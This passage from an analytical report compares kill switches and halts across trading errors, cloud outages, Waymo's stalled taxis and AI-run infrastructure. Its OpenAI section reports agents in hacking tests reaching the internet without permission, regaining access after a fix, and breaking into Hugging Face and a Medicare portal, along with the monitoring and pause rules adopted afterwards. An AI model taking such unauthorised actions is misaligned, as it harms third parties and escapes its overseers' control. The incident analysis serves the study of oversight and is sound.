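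Trading is concentrated around the opening, however, and on 24 August 2015 investors sent several times as many market orders as usual. A limit set at twice the usual pace would have cut off many firms whose systems were working properly, just when the market was short of buyers.

Low limits can also interrupt a hedge partway. Suppose a dealer buys $30 million of a fund from a customer and starts selling $30 million of the shares the fund holds, so that gains on one side cancel losses on the other. If the exchange limits the total value of the dealer's trades to $50 million, it cuts the dealer off after $20 million of sales. The dealer is left with $10 million of the fund unhedged and has to finish the hedge on another exchange. The sales reduced the dealer's risk, but the limit counted them as adding to it. A limit on the net position would have let the hedge through, but that kind of limit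 would have missed most of Knight's trading.

Firms have good reasons to set limits high. Market makers said their automatic risk limits were one reason they bought less than they wanted in August 2015. In 2010, many firms withdrew at once, leaving sell orders to trade at a penny. A switch that trips too easily removes one firm's orders, but a violent market can trip many firms' switches together and leave the market without liquidity.

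### Why nothing stopped Knight automatically

Knight had a limit that would have caught the fault within a second. Its internal 33 Account held trades that its systems could not match to a customer's order, and Knight had given the account a gross limit of $2 million. But the limit was not connected to the router, which kept sending orders while the account filled with billions of dollars of shares.

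Knight's senior staff noticed the positions at the opening, but the program they were watching did not display the limits, raised no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. The 33 Account also held positions from several sources, so nobody could tell quickly where the new ones came from. Knight's technicians then looked for the fault while the router was still trading. With a kill switch, somebody could have stopped the router before looking for the bad server, and the search would have added no losses beyond those on the existing position.

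The SEC suggested that Knight could have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, a check that does not require choosing a dollar limit. The router received 212 customer orders and sent out millions, a ratio that sound trading would not produce. Another part of Knight's system registered that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this on to the router.

One of Knight's trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically when they passed a profit-and-loss limit. Knight had also had an earlier warning. After a disaster-recovery test in October 2011, a trading desk kept using the test data on Monday morning to generate real quotes, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not consider whether other systems could send mistaken orders. Its compliance staff had concluded that Knight satisfied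 the Market Access Rule without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

The error also hurt other investors. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10 percent, so people who traded those stocks that morning got distorted prices. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in a case that the law firm WilmerHale identified as the SEC's first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule. Nasdaq and the Chicago Board Options Exchange had already brought their own cases.

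### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

Ten years later another firm flooded the market with orders it did not want, in London, although the UK had much more explicit rules by then. On the morning of 2 May 2022, a UK public holiday, a trader at Citigroup wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge part of a client's trade, but typed 58 million into the field for index units instead of the field for dollars. At $7,684 a unit, this created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

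The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises large banks, describes how several safeguards failed one after another. The trader checked a field that should have shown the basket's value, but a data feed was down and the software used −1 as the price of the index. The field therefore showed minus 58 million, which looked about right. A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, 18 at a time, and the trader overrode all those that a trader could override. One of these was a warning for baskets above $100 million, which could not calculate the basket's value without market data and appeared at the bottom of the list.

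According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), blocks the trader could not override stopped $248 billion of the basket. A second pop-up showed that the rest was worth about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK. After a few more blocks, $189 billion went to an algorithm that would sell it in small slices over the rest of the day.

The algorithm began selling at about 9 a.m. Within five minutes, an index of European shares outside the UK was down just over 4 percent from its previous close. At 9:07 the trader checked a colleague's booking, expecting a long position of about $1.1 billion, but saw a rapidly growing short position of $800 million. The trader found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 9:10:30. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and it lost $48 million.

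Citigroup was selling around $140 million a minute, close to Knight's average pace, but stopped after about 10 minutes, compared with 45 at Knight. The Citigroup trader could recognise the error because it was the trader's own, whereas nobody at Knight had knowingly done anything wrong. If the pace of selling was steady, about a third of it happened after the trader opened the screen that showed the problem.

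Selling the order in small slices did more than any alarm to make the recovery possible. In ten minutes the algorithm had sold less than 1 percent of the $189 billion. Citigroup used slicing to get a good average price, but it also left time to correct the mistake before it took full effect, time that tight coupling removes. While the algorithm ran, other controls suspended 242 of the remaining orders, worth $163 billion.

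The staff responsible for catching such errors did not stop it. The desk that normally monitored the algorithms was on leave. Its stand-ins did not pass on 284 alerts about unusually large orders, and searched the newswires for an explanation as European prices fell. A second monitoring team emailed the stand-ins at 9:31, 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled, and followed up four hours later when nobody replied.

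Citigroup's New York desk had blocked baskets above a set total value since 2013, but its London desk had no such block. A block of this kind avoids the dilemma of the limits on Knight's trading. A ceiling of $5 billion would have been 86 times the size of the basket the trader wanted and still far below the one the trader created. Limits on order size work well against typing errors because the mistaken orders are often far too large. They would not have caught Knight's fault, which produced millions of separate orders.

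Another of Citigroup's controls suspends an order once the stock's price has moved too far. Staff raised its trigger from 5 to 15 percent in March 2020 because the pandemic had made prices volatile, and nobody reviewed the setting until after the error two years later, when the control suspended only eight orders. Loosening a control in a crisis may be sensible, but firms need to remember to tighten it afterwards.

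The two regulators fined Citigroup £33.9 million and £27.8 million in May 2024. 11KBW (2024), a barristers' chambers, reports that the Prudential Regulation Authority's fine was its first enforcement action under its rules on algorithmic trading.

### What supervisors' reviews achieved

The Prudential Regulation Authority began giving Citigroup repeated feedback about weaknesses in its trading controls in 2018, long before the error. Citigroup's internal auditors also reported problems, and in September 2021 they rated the monitoring and testing of its electronic trading as needing considerable improvement. The firm fixed most of the problems identified in the internal reports, but the London desk still had no block on the value of a basket.

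After the error, the Prudential Regulation Authority ordered an independent review. The review found that Citigroup had promptly repaired the controls involved but had been testing each system separately rather than following an order through all of them. Separate tests can miss an erroneous order that passes through the whole chain while each system works as designed. Citigroup planned to finish the remaining repairs by the end of 2025, more than three years after the error.

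Knight's internal reviews had a similar gap. Reviewers listed the existing controls and checked that they worked, but did not consider what would happen if the router itself went wrong. Such a review can confirm that a kill switch exists without establishing whether anybody would use it in time. A drill would be more informative. For instance, supervisors could time how long a firm takes to stop a test program when asked without warning.

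### How little the public record shows

Neither case shows how an exchange's kill switch performs. Knight's failure came before Nasdaq's switch existed, and at Citigroup the trader cancelled the order. UK rules already required Citigroup to be able to cancel all its orders immediately, but the Prudential Regulation Authority's timeline of those minutes does not mention a firm-wide switch, only that the trader needed several attempts to cancel. A firm-wide switch might have saved a minute or two, or it might have stopped a great deal of sound trading to cancel one basket.

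Nasdaq's public description of its kill switch explains the mechanism but not how many firms have set limits, how high the limits are or how often they have tripped. When a switch works, the result is a small loss and a telephone call, which nobody has much reason to publicise, whereas regulators write long accounts of the cases in which controls failed. The public record would therefore look much the same whether kill switches stopped a faulty program every week or most firms had never set a limit.

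The record also doesn't show how often a kill switch cuts off a firm with nothing wrong, or whether firms find the fault before they ask to trade again or just raise the limit. The exchanges could answer much of this. Nasdaq's staff receive a notice every time its switch trips, and the firm has to call them before it can resume trading. An anonymous list of those calls, with the cause of each trip and how long the firm took to return, would show whether firms use the time to find and fix faults.

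## Stopping automated systems outside finance: incident reports

Exchanges publish almost nothing about how their kill switches perform, but companies that run cloud services, security software and driverless taxis often publish a report after a serious failure. The better reports include when the fault began, when staff noticed it, when they stopped it and when service returned. These times are relevant to all four tests, especially whether a stop comes before the harm is done and whether the restart is safe. Like the public record on kill switches, these reports tend to leave out faults that somebody stopped early.

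Most of the systems that failed were ordinary software that followed instructions people wrote. The driverless taxis that stopped in San Francisco in 2025 and the OpenAI agents that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 used trained AI models to choose what to do next.

Cloud failures also differ from Knight Capital's. Knight's software did too much, so stopping it would have ended the damage. In a cloud outage, a system has usually stopped doing its job, and the remedy is to switch off the broken part so that the rest can work. Cloud outages are good evidence of how fast people can notice and correct a fault, but weaker evidence for halting a whole system.

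### Two off switches prepared in advance

Before Google's cloud services answer a request from another company's program, a component called Service Control checks it, for instance to see whether the customer has used up its quota. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status notice from one of Google's customers, reproduces Google's report on the failure of Service Control on 12 June 2025. Two weeks earlier, Google had added a new quota check, along with a "red button" that could turn it off. Google released the code one region at a time, but nothing triggered the new check during the release, so a mistake in it went unnoticed.

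At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy update with blank fields entered the system, and Google's database copied it around the world within seconds. The new code could not handle blank fields, so Service Control crashed repeatedly in every region.

Google's engineers were working on the problem within two minutes and had found the cause within ten. Although the red button already existed, they took about 15 more minutes to get it ready and another 15 to apply it everywhere, about 40 minutes in total. They had to find the cause first because the button turned off only one check, whereas a firm-wide kill switch can be used without knowing the cause.

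The restart took longer than everything before it. In some of Google's largest regions, many copies of Service Control started at once and overloaded the database they all read from. Programs can avoid this by waiting a random and increasing time before each new attempt, but Google had not built that into Service Control. Engineers had to limit how many copies started at once, and full recovery in the Iowa region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes from the start of the outage. Most regions recovered within two hours, according to Google's preliminary analysis, which TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* reproduces.

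Google's customers were slower to find out what was wrong. The company posted its first notice about an hour after the crashes began, because the outage had also disabled its status page. Some customers also lost their own monitoring, which ran on Google Cloud. GitLab, which hosts software projects, had its services disrupted for 2 hours and 56 minutes, according to its *Incident Review* (2025).

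On 5 December 2025 a kill switch caused a failure at Cloudflare, which filters and carries traffic for a large number of websites. Its engineers were changing a filter to protect customers from a newly disclosed security flaw. An internal testing tool could not handle the change, so they turned the tool off with a kill switch built for disabling faulty rules. Cloudflare (2025) reports that staff had used the switch successfully several times before, but never on this type of rule. The switch skipped the rule as intended, but a later step in the program failed because the rule's result was missing. Websites that accounted for about 28 percent of the traffic Cloudflare handles began returning errors.

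The change took effect at 08:47 UTC and reached the whole network a minute later. Automated alerts led staff to declare an incident at 08:50. They reversed the change at 09:11, and service was back at 09:12. The error in the code had gone undetected for many years.

The switch did so much damage because it used a system that sends changes to every server within seconds. A kill switch needs that speed in an emergency, but turning off a testing tool that did not affect customers was not an emergency. Cloudflare was already releasing the change to the filter gradually, and releasing the second change the same way would probably have exposed the error on a few servers. The speed also helped with the repair, because the reversal reached the whole network in a minute.

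A kill switch contributed to Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025, as a safety device did to the accident at Three Mile Island. Safety devices can contain faults that go unnoticed because the devices are rarely used. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), a commentary on software reliability, nevertheless defends kill switches, because operators cope better with unexpected behaviour when they have more ways to change a running system. The outage is a stronger reason to test a kill switch on every kind of rule it might have to stop than to do without one.

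A different change had spread through Cloudflare's network on 18 November and disrupted traffic for about two hours and ten minutes. Cloudflare had planned safeguards against a repeat but had not finished them when the second outage occurred on 5 December. Two weeks later, Cloudflare (2025) announced a company-wide programme called "Code Orange: Fail Small" to stop a single mistake from spreading so far.

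Both companies also decided that a broken check should let traffic through instead of blocking it, which engineers call failing open. Whether this is safe depends on what the check protects. If Google's quota checks fail open, some customers may exceed their quotas for a while. If a security filter fails open, it could let an attack through, and Cloudflare expects to let some customers choose which risk they prefer.

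### A quick withdrawal and a slow repair

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, a security company, sent a faulty update to its software on customers' computers. The software expected 20 pieces of data and received 21, which made Windows crash. The software includes AI models, but the update was separate configuration data, so this was a failure of ordinary automation. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. The review does not record when anyone noticed the fault.

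Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reported that more than eight million devices crashed in those 78 minutes. ABC News' *Crowdstrike blames update for letting bad data slip through* describes grounded flights, television channels off air and disruption at banks, hospitals and shops. Withdrawing the update protected computers that had not yet received it, but did not fix those that had already crashed. CrowdStrike and its customers first repaired those by hand, and CrowdStrike introduced automated repair methods only on 22 July.

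CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that the number of its Windows installations online was over 97 percent of its level in the week before the update on 24 July, and about 99 percent on 29 July. These figures probably make the repair look faster than it was, because they include installations that never crashed. The share of crashed machines that had recovered by each date must have been lower.

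CrowdStrike already released new versions of its software in stages, but it had treated this kind of update as routine data. Its main remedy was to send such updates to a small group of machines first. If the first group had contained 1 percent of the machines that crashed, and CrowdStrike had stopped there, about 80,000 would have needed repair instead of eight million. Like the slicing of Citigroup's mistaken order, a staged release limits how much harm a fault can do before anyone reacts.

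### Seven minutes on batteries

A power failure at a Google data centre in the UK in October 2026 is a rare case in which the recovery window is known almost exactly. The building had batteries designed to last about five minutes, long enough for an automatic controller to start the diesel generators. Google Cloud (2026) reports that a cable fault cut the mains supply at 22:53 Pacific time on 19 October, which was early morning in London.

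The generators did not start. Staff had disconnected the building's other main supply line for repairs, but the controller's sensor was on the side of the break that still had electricity, so the controller treated the supply as healthy. It blocked a remote command from on-site staff to switch the building to another source for the same reason. They then began transferring the building to a standby supply, but the batteries ran out at 23:00, before staff had finished. Power did not return until 23:54.

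The people on site appear to have understood the danger while the batteries were still running. They ran out of time because the control they needed relied on the same faulty reading as the failed automatic system. MRX's separate kill-switch screen addresses the same weakness.

Google has since rewritten its emergency procedure to include manual ways to start the generators and switch supplies while the batteries last, and on-site staff now practise it twice a shift.

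The rest of the recovery took more than five hours. Many storage devices had lost power abruptly and had to check and repair their data, so engineers held back other services until that work was far enough along. Most customers had their service back by 05:08. Meanwhile, customers' programs had moved to neighbouring data centres and used up the spare capacity there, so errors spread across a region that Google had designed to survive the loss of one site.

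Google's AI services had also failed earlier that year, though the fault was in ordinary software. On 27 February 2026 a configuration change overloaded a safety filter that all Gemini models share. The errors began at 04:37 Pacific time, and an automated alert reached engineers at 04:54. They reversed the change, and service was fully back at 06:35. Google does not say when they began the reversal.

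### Taxis that stopped in traffic

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and put many traffic lights out. Waymo's driverless taxis began to stop in the road, some in the middle of intersections, while other drivers swerved around them, according to IMPO's *Waymos Caused Chaos During San Francisco Power Outage*.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) explains that a car may also request confirmation before it crosses. Waymo introduced these checks early on as a precaution, and they worked in smaller outages. In a larger outage, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in a day, and the requests arrived faster than Waymo could answer them.

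Such a system can fail suddenly. Suppose a control room can answer 40 requests a minute and usually receives 30, so hardly any car waits. If requests rise to 60 a minute, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After 15 minutes, a new request is behind 300 others, and the car that sent it waits seven and a half minutes, possibly in the middle of a junction. Each check gives people a chance to correct a mistake, but when many cars need one at once, the wait itself causes harm.

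Waymo then paused its service and told the cars to pull over, park and return to their depots in waves. Freezing every car in place would have made the streets worse, because a taxi stopped in an intersection is an obstacle. A taxi is close to a safe state once it is parked, but it has to keep driving until it reaches a suitable place, so the system must still work well enough to get it there.

Restarting was also complicated. Some of the taxis were blocking others, according to a legal commentary published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Clearing the road may then mean moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the operator treats each car separately.

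Waymo blames most of the gridlock on the outage and the number of dark signals. The company has an interest in that explanation, although severe traffic is to be expected when a city loses so many lights. Its report contains no clock times. ThaiCERT's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Service After Power Outage in San Francisco* (2025) puts the start of the power cut at about 1:09 p.m., and IMPO reports that Waymo paused its service on Saturday evening, so several hours passed before it stopped taking passengers. IMPO says service resumed on Sunday afternoon, while Fortune (2025) says it resumed on Sunday evening.

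Waymo is now giving its cars more information about power cuts so they can cross dark intersections more decisively. This should mean fewer stranded taxis, but also fewer chances for someone to correct a car's mistake.

### OpenAI's agents in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out hacking tasks. The models worked as agents, choosing and taking their own actions on computers, and they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the main intrusion to 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face's own account, summarised by Fortune (2026), has the activity starting on 9 July.

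Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask whether the attack had affected it. On 19 July a security alert flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's network, and staff began stopping the tests. They connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, a week after the intrusion had ended. The halt came too late to protect Hugging Face, but the agents had been active inside OpenAI's network until then.

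OpenAI had missed earlier chances to act. In late May one of its teams saw agents communicating with one another and reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled the security response in July did not know how significant this was. On 4 July heavy activity by the agents took down an internal service that supplies software to OpenAI's research systems. The security team opened an incident on 5 July, closed a known weakness and rebuilt the service. OpenAI then resumed the tests, and by 8 July the agents had regained internet access.

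Of these cases, this is the closest to an AI agent operating a production system, one that people rely on for daily work. OpenAI had given the agents access to the service but had not put them in charge of it. Staff had ample time to repair the service in the days between the outage and the rebuild, and they did. But they did not yet understand what the agents' behaviour meant, so they restarted the tests without fixing the cause.

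After 20 July OpenAI quarantined the model mainly responsible and delayed some of its training. On 26 August its largest planned training run was still on hold, and some other research was slowly resuming under new controls. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Previously, work continued while they investigated.

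Half an hour is short compared with the eight days between the start of the main intrusion and the alert. Fortune reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions in the attack. Spread evenly over five days, that is about 73 every half hour, though the activity probably came in bursts. Most of the actions failed, so 30 minutes might often be soon enough. OpenAI aims eventually to have its monitoring shut down severe cases without waiting for a person.

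The new rule depends on an alert. OpenAI already had software that monitored its models' written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI had by then improved its monitoring with hindsight.

### The Medicare portal

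A second case took much longer to come to light. On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

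OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of past activity that it began after the Hugging Face intrusion. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. The message went to an address for security tips from the public, and staff saw it almost 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox. After the weekend, the agency confirmed the weakness on 15 September, rated the impact as low and took the website offline at 6 p.m. that day.

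The site was shut down 88 days after the access. OpenAI took 54 days to find the incident and another 29 to report it, and Services Australia took five more to shut the site. OpenAI's review covered billions of agent runs, which may explain much of the delay in finding the incident but not the delay in reporting it. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company had taken "way too long" to tell the government.

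The shutdown could prevent another intrusion but not undo this one. The harm seems to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and the government called the incident minor. The website may never return in its old form, because the minister responsible asked for the data to move to the government's newer platform.

### Which stage took longest

The table gives the four times for each case. They come from the operators' own reports, except for Waymo's, which come from the press and ThaiCERT, and Services Australia's, which come from the released documents.

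| Case | Kind of system | Fault begins | Noticed | Stop applied | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024 (UTC) | Ordinary | 04:09 | Not stated | 05:27 | Over 97% by 24 July, about 99% by 29 July |
| Google Cloud, 12 June 2025 (Pacific) | Ordinary | About 10:45 | By 10:47 | By 11:25 | Up to 13:25 |
| Cloudflare, 5 December 2025 (UTC) | Ordinary | 08:47 | 08:50 | 09:11 | 09:12 |
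| Waymo, 20 December 2025 (Pacific) | AI | About 1:09 p.m. | Not stated | That evening | Next afternoon or evening |
| Gemini service, 27 February 2026 (Pacific) | Ordinary | 04:37 | 04:54 | Not stated | 06:35 |
| Medicare portal, 2026 (Australian dates) | AI | 19 June | OpenAI by 12 August, Services Australia on 11 September | 15 September | Not known |
| OpenAI's internal service, July 2026 | AI | 4 July | By 5 July | Not stated | By 8 July |
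| Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026 | AI | 11 July | 19 July | From 19 July | OpenAI's research partly resumed by 26 August |
| Google's UK data centre, 19–20 October 2026 (Pacific) | Ordinary | 22:53 | 23:04 | None; standby power at 23:54 | 05:08 |

In the failures of ordinary automation, noticing was quick wherever the operator gives a time. It took between 2 and 17 minutes, because customers' requests were failing and automated monitoring picked that up. Restoring took longest at CrowdStrike and in two of Google's three cases: about ten days for CrowdStrike's customers, two hours for Google Cloud in June 2025 and over five hours at the UK data centre. (The Gemini report does not give enough detail to separate stopping from restoring.)

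Cloudflare is the exception. Stopping the fault took 21 of the 25 minutes, and restoring service took one. Its servers were still running and only had to read the corrected setting, whereas CrowdStrike had left machines unable to start and Google's power failure had left storage devices that needed repair. Restart time seems to depend mostly on how much has broken before someone stops the fault, so an early stop can shorten the repair as well as limit the harm.

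In the two intrusions by AI agents, detection took the longest. OpenAI took eight days to detect the activity that led it to the Hugging Face intrusion and almost eight weeks to find the Medicare intrusion, but it began stopping its tests on the day of the July alert. An outage is easy to notice, but an agent can read files it should not see without disrupting anything. When the agents caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI opened an incident by the next day.

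The difference may therefore have more to do with the kind of harm than with AI. Human intruders can also go unnoticed when nothing stops working, and Waymo's stranded cars were on social media within hours. There are too few cases to tell which explanation is right. Either way, a faster stop button would have done little for Hugging Face or Services Australia, because nobody who could have pressed it knew there was anything to stop. Trading halts avoid this problem because they start when a price crosses a threshold, and everyone in the market can see the price.

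## Arguments over whether market halts would work for AI-run infrastructure

A visible price is one of several features that make a market unusually easy to halt. AI-run infrastructure, meaning services that people depend on and in which AI models make many of the decisions, may lack most of these features. In a power grid, a model might decide how much electricity each power station generates, a task called dispatch. In cloud computing, it might move customers' programs between machines and install updates. In logistics, it might route lorries and stock warehouses. A business might also run many software agents that send payments, write code and answer customers.

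Nobody appears to have tried a coordinated halt of AI-run infrastructure, so the evidence is mostly expert argument, which is relevant to all four tests but cannot settle any of them.

### What made markets easy to halt

Stock exchanges had five advantages when they designed their halts. Everyone could agree on the signal, such as a 7 percent fall in an index, because prices are public and mean the same to every trader. Trades passed through a limited number of gateways, the exchanges and the brokers that FINRA oversees. The SEC could bind all the competitors at once, so no exchange lost business by stopping while its rivals kept trading. A 15-minute pause also did fairly little harm, since shares do not deteriorate in that time. Exchanges could then restart with an auction, which uses price to decide whose orders go first.

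The table compares four kinds of infrastructure with that list.

| | Grid dispatch | Cloud operations | Logistics | Fleets of software agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agreed signal | Mostly. Frequency reveals a shortage of power, but not a risky schedule | Partly. Errors reveal an outage, but each company measures its own | No. Delays appear late and in many places | No. An agent can read the wrong files without disrupting anything |
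| Few gateways | Yes. One operator instructs the large power stations in an area | Partly. Each company controls only its own network | Partly. Ports are few, but roads and warehouses are many | Partly. A few companies host the leading models, but anyone can run an open one |
| Authority over all competitors | Mostly, within one country or region | No | Partly. A government can close its own ports and roads | No |
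| Paused state that keeps | No. Supply must match demand every second | Partly. Engineers can freeze updates, but customers need the service | Partly. A parked lorry is safe, but food and medicines spoil | Sometimes. A half-finished payment may be worse than none |
| Orderly restart | Partly. Engineers restore power area by area, over hours | Partly. Engineers can restart in stages | Partly. Staff must clear a backlog without a price to rank it | No. Somebody must first find out what each agent did |

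The power grid has the best signal for triggering a halt. Alternating current completes 50 or 60 cycles a second, and this frequency drops across the whole network when demand exceeds supply. Many grids already disconnect some customers automatically when the frequency drops too far, to keep the power on for the rest. But a grid is also the hardest system to pause, because it stores little electricity.

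A short halt in logistics can cause a long disruption. Suppose a depot can handle 10,000 parcels a day and normally receives 9,000. If it stops for one day, it needs nine days to clear the backlog of 9,000 parcels, because it can handle only 1,000 extra parcels a day. A depot that normally runs at half capacity would need one day. A stock market, by contrast, can clear its backlog in a single auction because matching a million orders takes hardly longer than matching a thousand.

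### Stopping the model without stopping the service

A market-wide halt can stop all trading because people can do without it for 15 minutes. They can't do without electricity or payments for long, so an operator would have to stop the AI model while keeping the service running some other way, perhaps with older software, a fixed schedule or staff. Whether the system reached a safe state would then depend on how well the substitute worked.

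In its October 2024 *Global Financial Stability Report*, the IMF warns that trading models may shut down in an unfamiliar crisis and leave people to handle a huge number of trades. If a firm's programs make 50,000 decisions an hour and a trained person can make 100, the firm would need 500 people ready to take over, which is more than any firm would pay to keep on standby.

In *AI and financial stability* (2025), Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, makes a general argument against kill switches. He argues that financial systems may come to depend on AI to function, so that shutting it down causes more disruption than the fault. He also expects automation to cut junior jobs in risk and operations, which would leave fewer people able to supervise the automated systems. He doubts promises to always keep a person involved, because he expects firms to drop the practice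 if it costs them enough.

According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), some members of a panel that advises UK regulators raised the same problem with payments. They asked whether using a kill switch to shut off a faulty system could also impede payments across the financial system. A delayed payment can leave the recipient unable to pay somebody else, whereas a delayed share sale usually harms only the seller. The members' views are not the Bank's policy.

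One remedy is to arrange a substitute. Euronext reported that Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June 2026 that the Bank was considering "enhanced recovery", in which one bank could take over another's basic functions during a disruption. This loosens coupling, as a substitute lecturer does in Perrow's university example, but it only works if the second bank does not rely on the same faulty model.

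### Rivals that nobody can halt together

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who works at the Center for a New American Security think tank, wrote in Foreign Policy (2018) that regulators can use circuit breakers to take a stock offline, but that "battlefields lack these fail-safes". In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, he described a possible "flash war", in which automated systems escalate a conflict too fast for people to control.

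The SEC could order every US exchange to stop trading, but no authority can order two opposing armies to stop fighting. A commander who pauses alone gives the enemy an advantage. Luisa Rodriguez, the interviewer, describes the danger as having "no way for humans to call a timeout". She quotes Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who asked how the United States would respond if its competitors' machines made bad decisions but made them faster.

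The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania draws a more hopeful lesson from the 2010 crash and calls stock-specific circuit breakers a promising approach for military AI. The two positions are partly compatible. Halting its own software would help an army if that software had misread a radar signal, but a one-sided halt does little about the runaway exchange that Scharre fears, because the army cannot stop its opponent's software.

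Competing companies face a milder version of this problem. A delivery firm that pauses its agents may lose customers to one that does not. But unlike two armies, the firms operate under a government that can require both to stop.

### Crises that outrun the authorities

Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada have also modelled how AI could change financial crises. In their game-theoretic model, set out in Danielsson (2024), each participant's best choice depends on what the others do, and AI makes crises faster and more severe. Danielsson thinks a crisis that once took days or weeks could take minutes or hours.

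When a shock hits, each firm can stay or run, which means selling and withdrawing its funding. If the shock looks small, staying is more profitable, and an AI system that buys while others sell steadies the market. If the shock looks dangerous, the first firm to sell gets the best price and the last may go bankrupt. AI systems would act on this sooner than people do, and those with similar data and training may all reach the same conclusion.

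A halt pauses selling but doesn't remove the reason for it. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) therefore propose triggered facilities, under which a central bank commits to step in automatically when a published condition is met. Central banks generally prefer to decide case by case, which may take too long.

An invented example shows how such a promise could prevent a run. A bank's program can sell a bond now for $92. If it waits and the other banks also wait, the bond will be worth $100. If the others sell, the price will collapse and the program will have to sell at $70. With *p* as the probability that the others sell, the program should sell now if

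100 × (1 − *p*) + 70 × *p* < 92, or *p* > 27 percent.

Now suppose the central bank has promised to buy the bond at $90. The worst outcome improves from $70 to $90, so the program should sell now only if *p* is above 80 percent. A promise to buy at $92 or more would remove the reason to sell early, whatever the other banks did. If every program accounts for such a promise, the run may never start and the central bank may never have to buy a bond.

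Danielsson acknowledges that the promise also has a drawback. A bank that cannot lose more than $10 on a bond has a reason to buy too many, and a program might learn to push the price down until the central bank starts buying. The rule would need a trigger that is hard to manipulate and a price low enough that sellers still take a substantial loss.

Triggered central bank facilities would also address only a shortage of willing buyers. They would not stop a faulty program like Knight Capital's in 2012, which would have kept trading with the central bank. Similarly, a reserve generator that starts when a power grid's frequency drops replaces missing supply but does not repair the fault that caused the shortage.

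Danielsson and Uthemann also want regulators to run AI systems that communicate directly with those of private firms. A regulator could then ask, before a crisis, how each firm's system would respond to a shock or an official intervention. This could reveal some problems that would otherwise first appear in a real halt. The answers might still be unreliable if Danielsson is right that crises, which by his count occur about once in 43 years, are too rare to provide AI with much training data.

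### What regulators might change

The IMF expects AI to help prices absorb new information faster, and says that exchanges may need to reset their circuit breakers as markets change. The price bands on US stocks show why. A large company's stock normally has to fall about 1.6 to 2 percent a minute to trigger a pause. If bad news lowers its value by 6 percent and traders take ten minutes to work this out, the stock falls 0.6 percent a minute and trading continues. If AI traders work it out in one minute, the same justified fall triggers a pause. Pauses could become more common in faster markets even if faults did not.

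Wider bands would reduce unnecessary pauses but let a faulty program do more harm before trading paused. The IMF warns that badly designed circuit breakers can make volatility worse, and suggests testing trading algorithms under extreme conditions in controlled environments. These tests could include a halt and a reopening, which most of the models and experiments on halts leave out or simplify.

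In 2024, most of the market participants the IMF consulted were uncomfortable with AI trading without human oversight. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) reported that autonomous trading models did not yet seem to be widely used. In a survey of UK financial firms, 55 percent of AI applications made some decisions autonomously, but only 2 percent were fully autonomous. The Bank was concerned that firms using similar models would sell together in a crisis, or that a model might learn that market stress was profitable and try to cause it.

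The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee later asked for more work on the use of AI agents in payments and financial markets (*Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*, 2026). Insurance Journal (2026) reported in April that the Bank was testing for "herding" by AI agents, and that Breeden rejected MPs' criticism that the Bank was taking a "wait-and-see" approach. Computer Weekly reports that the Bank is running simulations with Germany's Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements to find out which design features cause agents to herd.

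In *Agents of change*, a speech at a European Central Bank conference, Breeden (2026) raised the possibility of guardrails, comparable to existing halts, that could restrict or suspend trading across a whole market when malfunctioning AI sets off a crash. The law firm Burges Salmon quoted this passage. Breeden also raised the idea of writing public policy goals into AI agents' objectives, and thought it unrealistic to rely on a person to approve everything an agent does.

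A halt aimed at faulty AI would need a way to recognise it. Regulators took almost five months to publish their explanation of the 2010 crash, so nobody could expect them to identify a faulty model within minutes. A halt triggered only by prices would be much like existing circuit breakers. A halt on AI trading alone, similar to South Korea's sidecar, which briefly stops program selling, could also remove the programs that were willing to buy.

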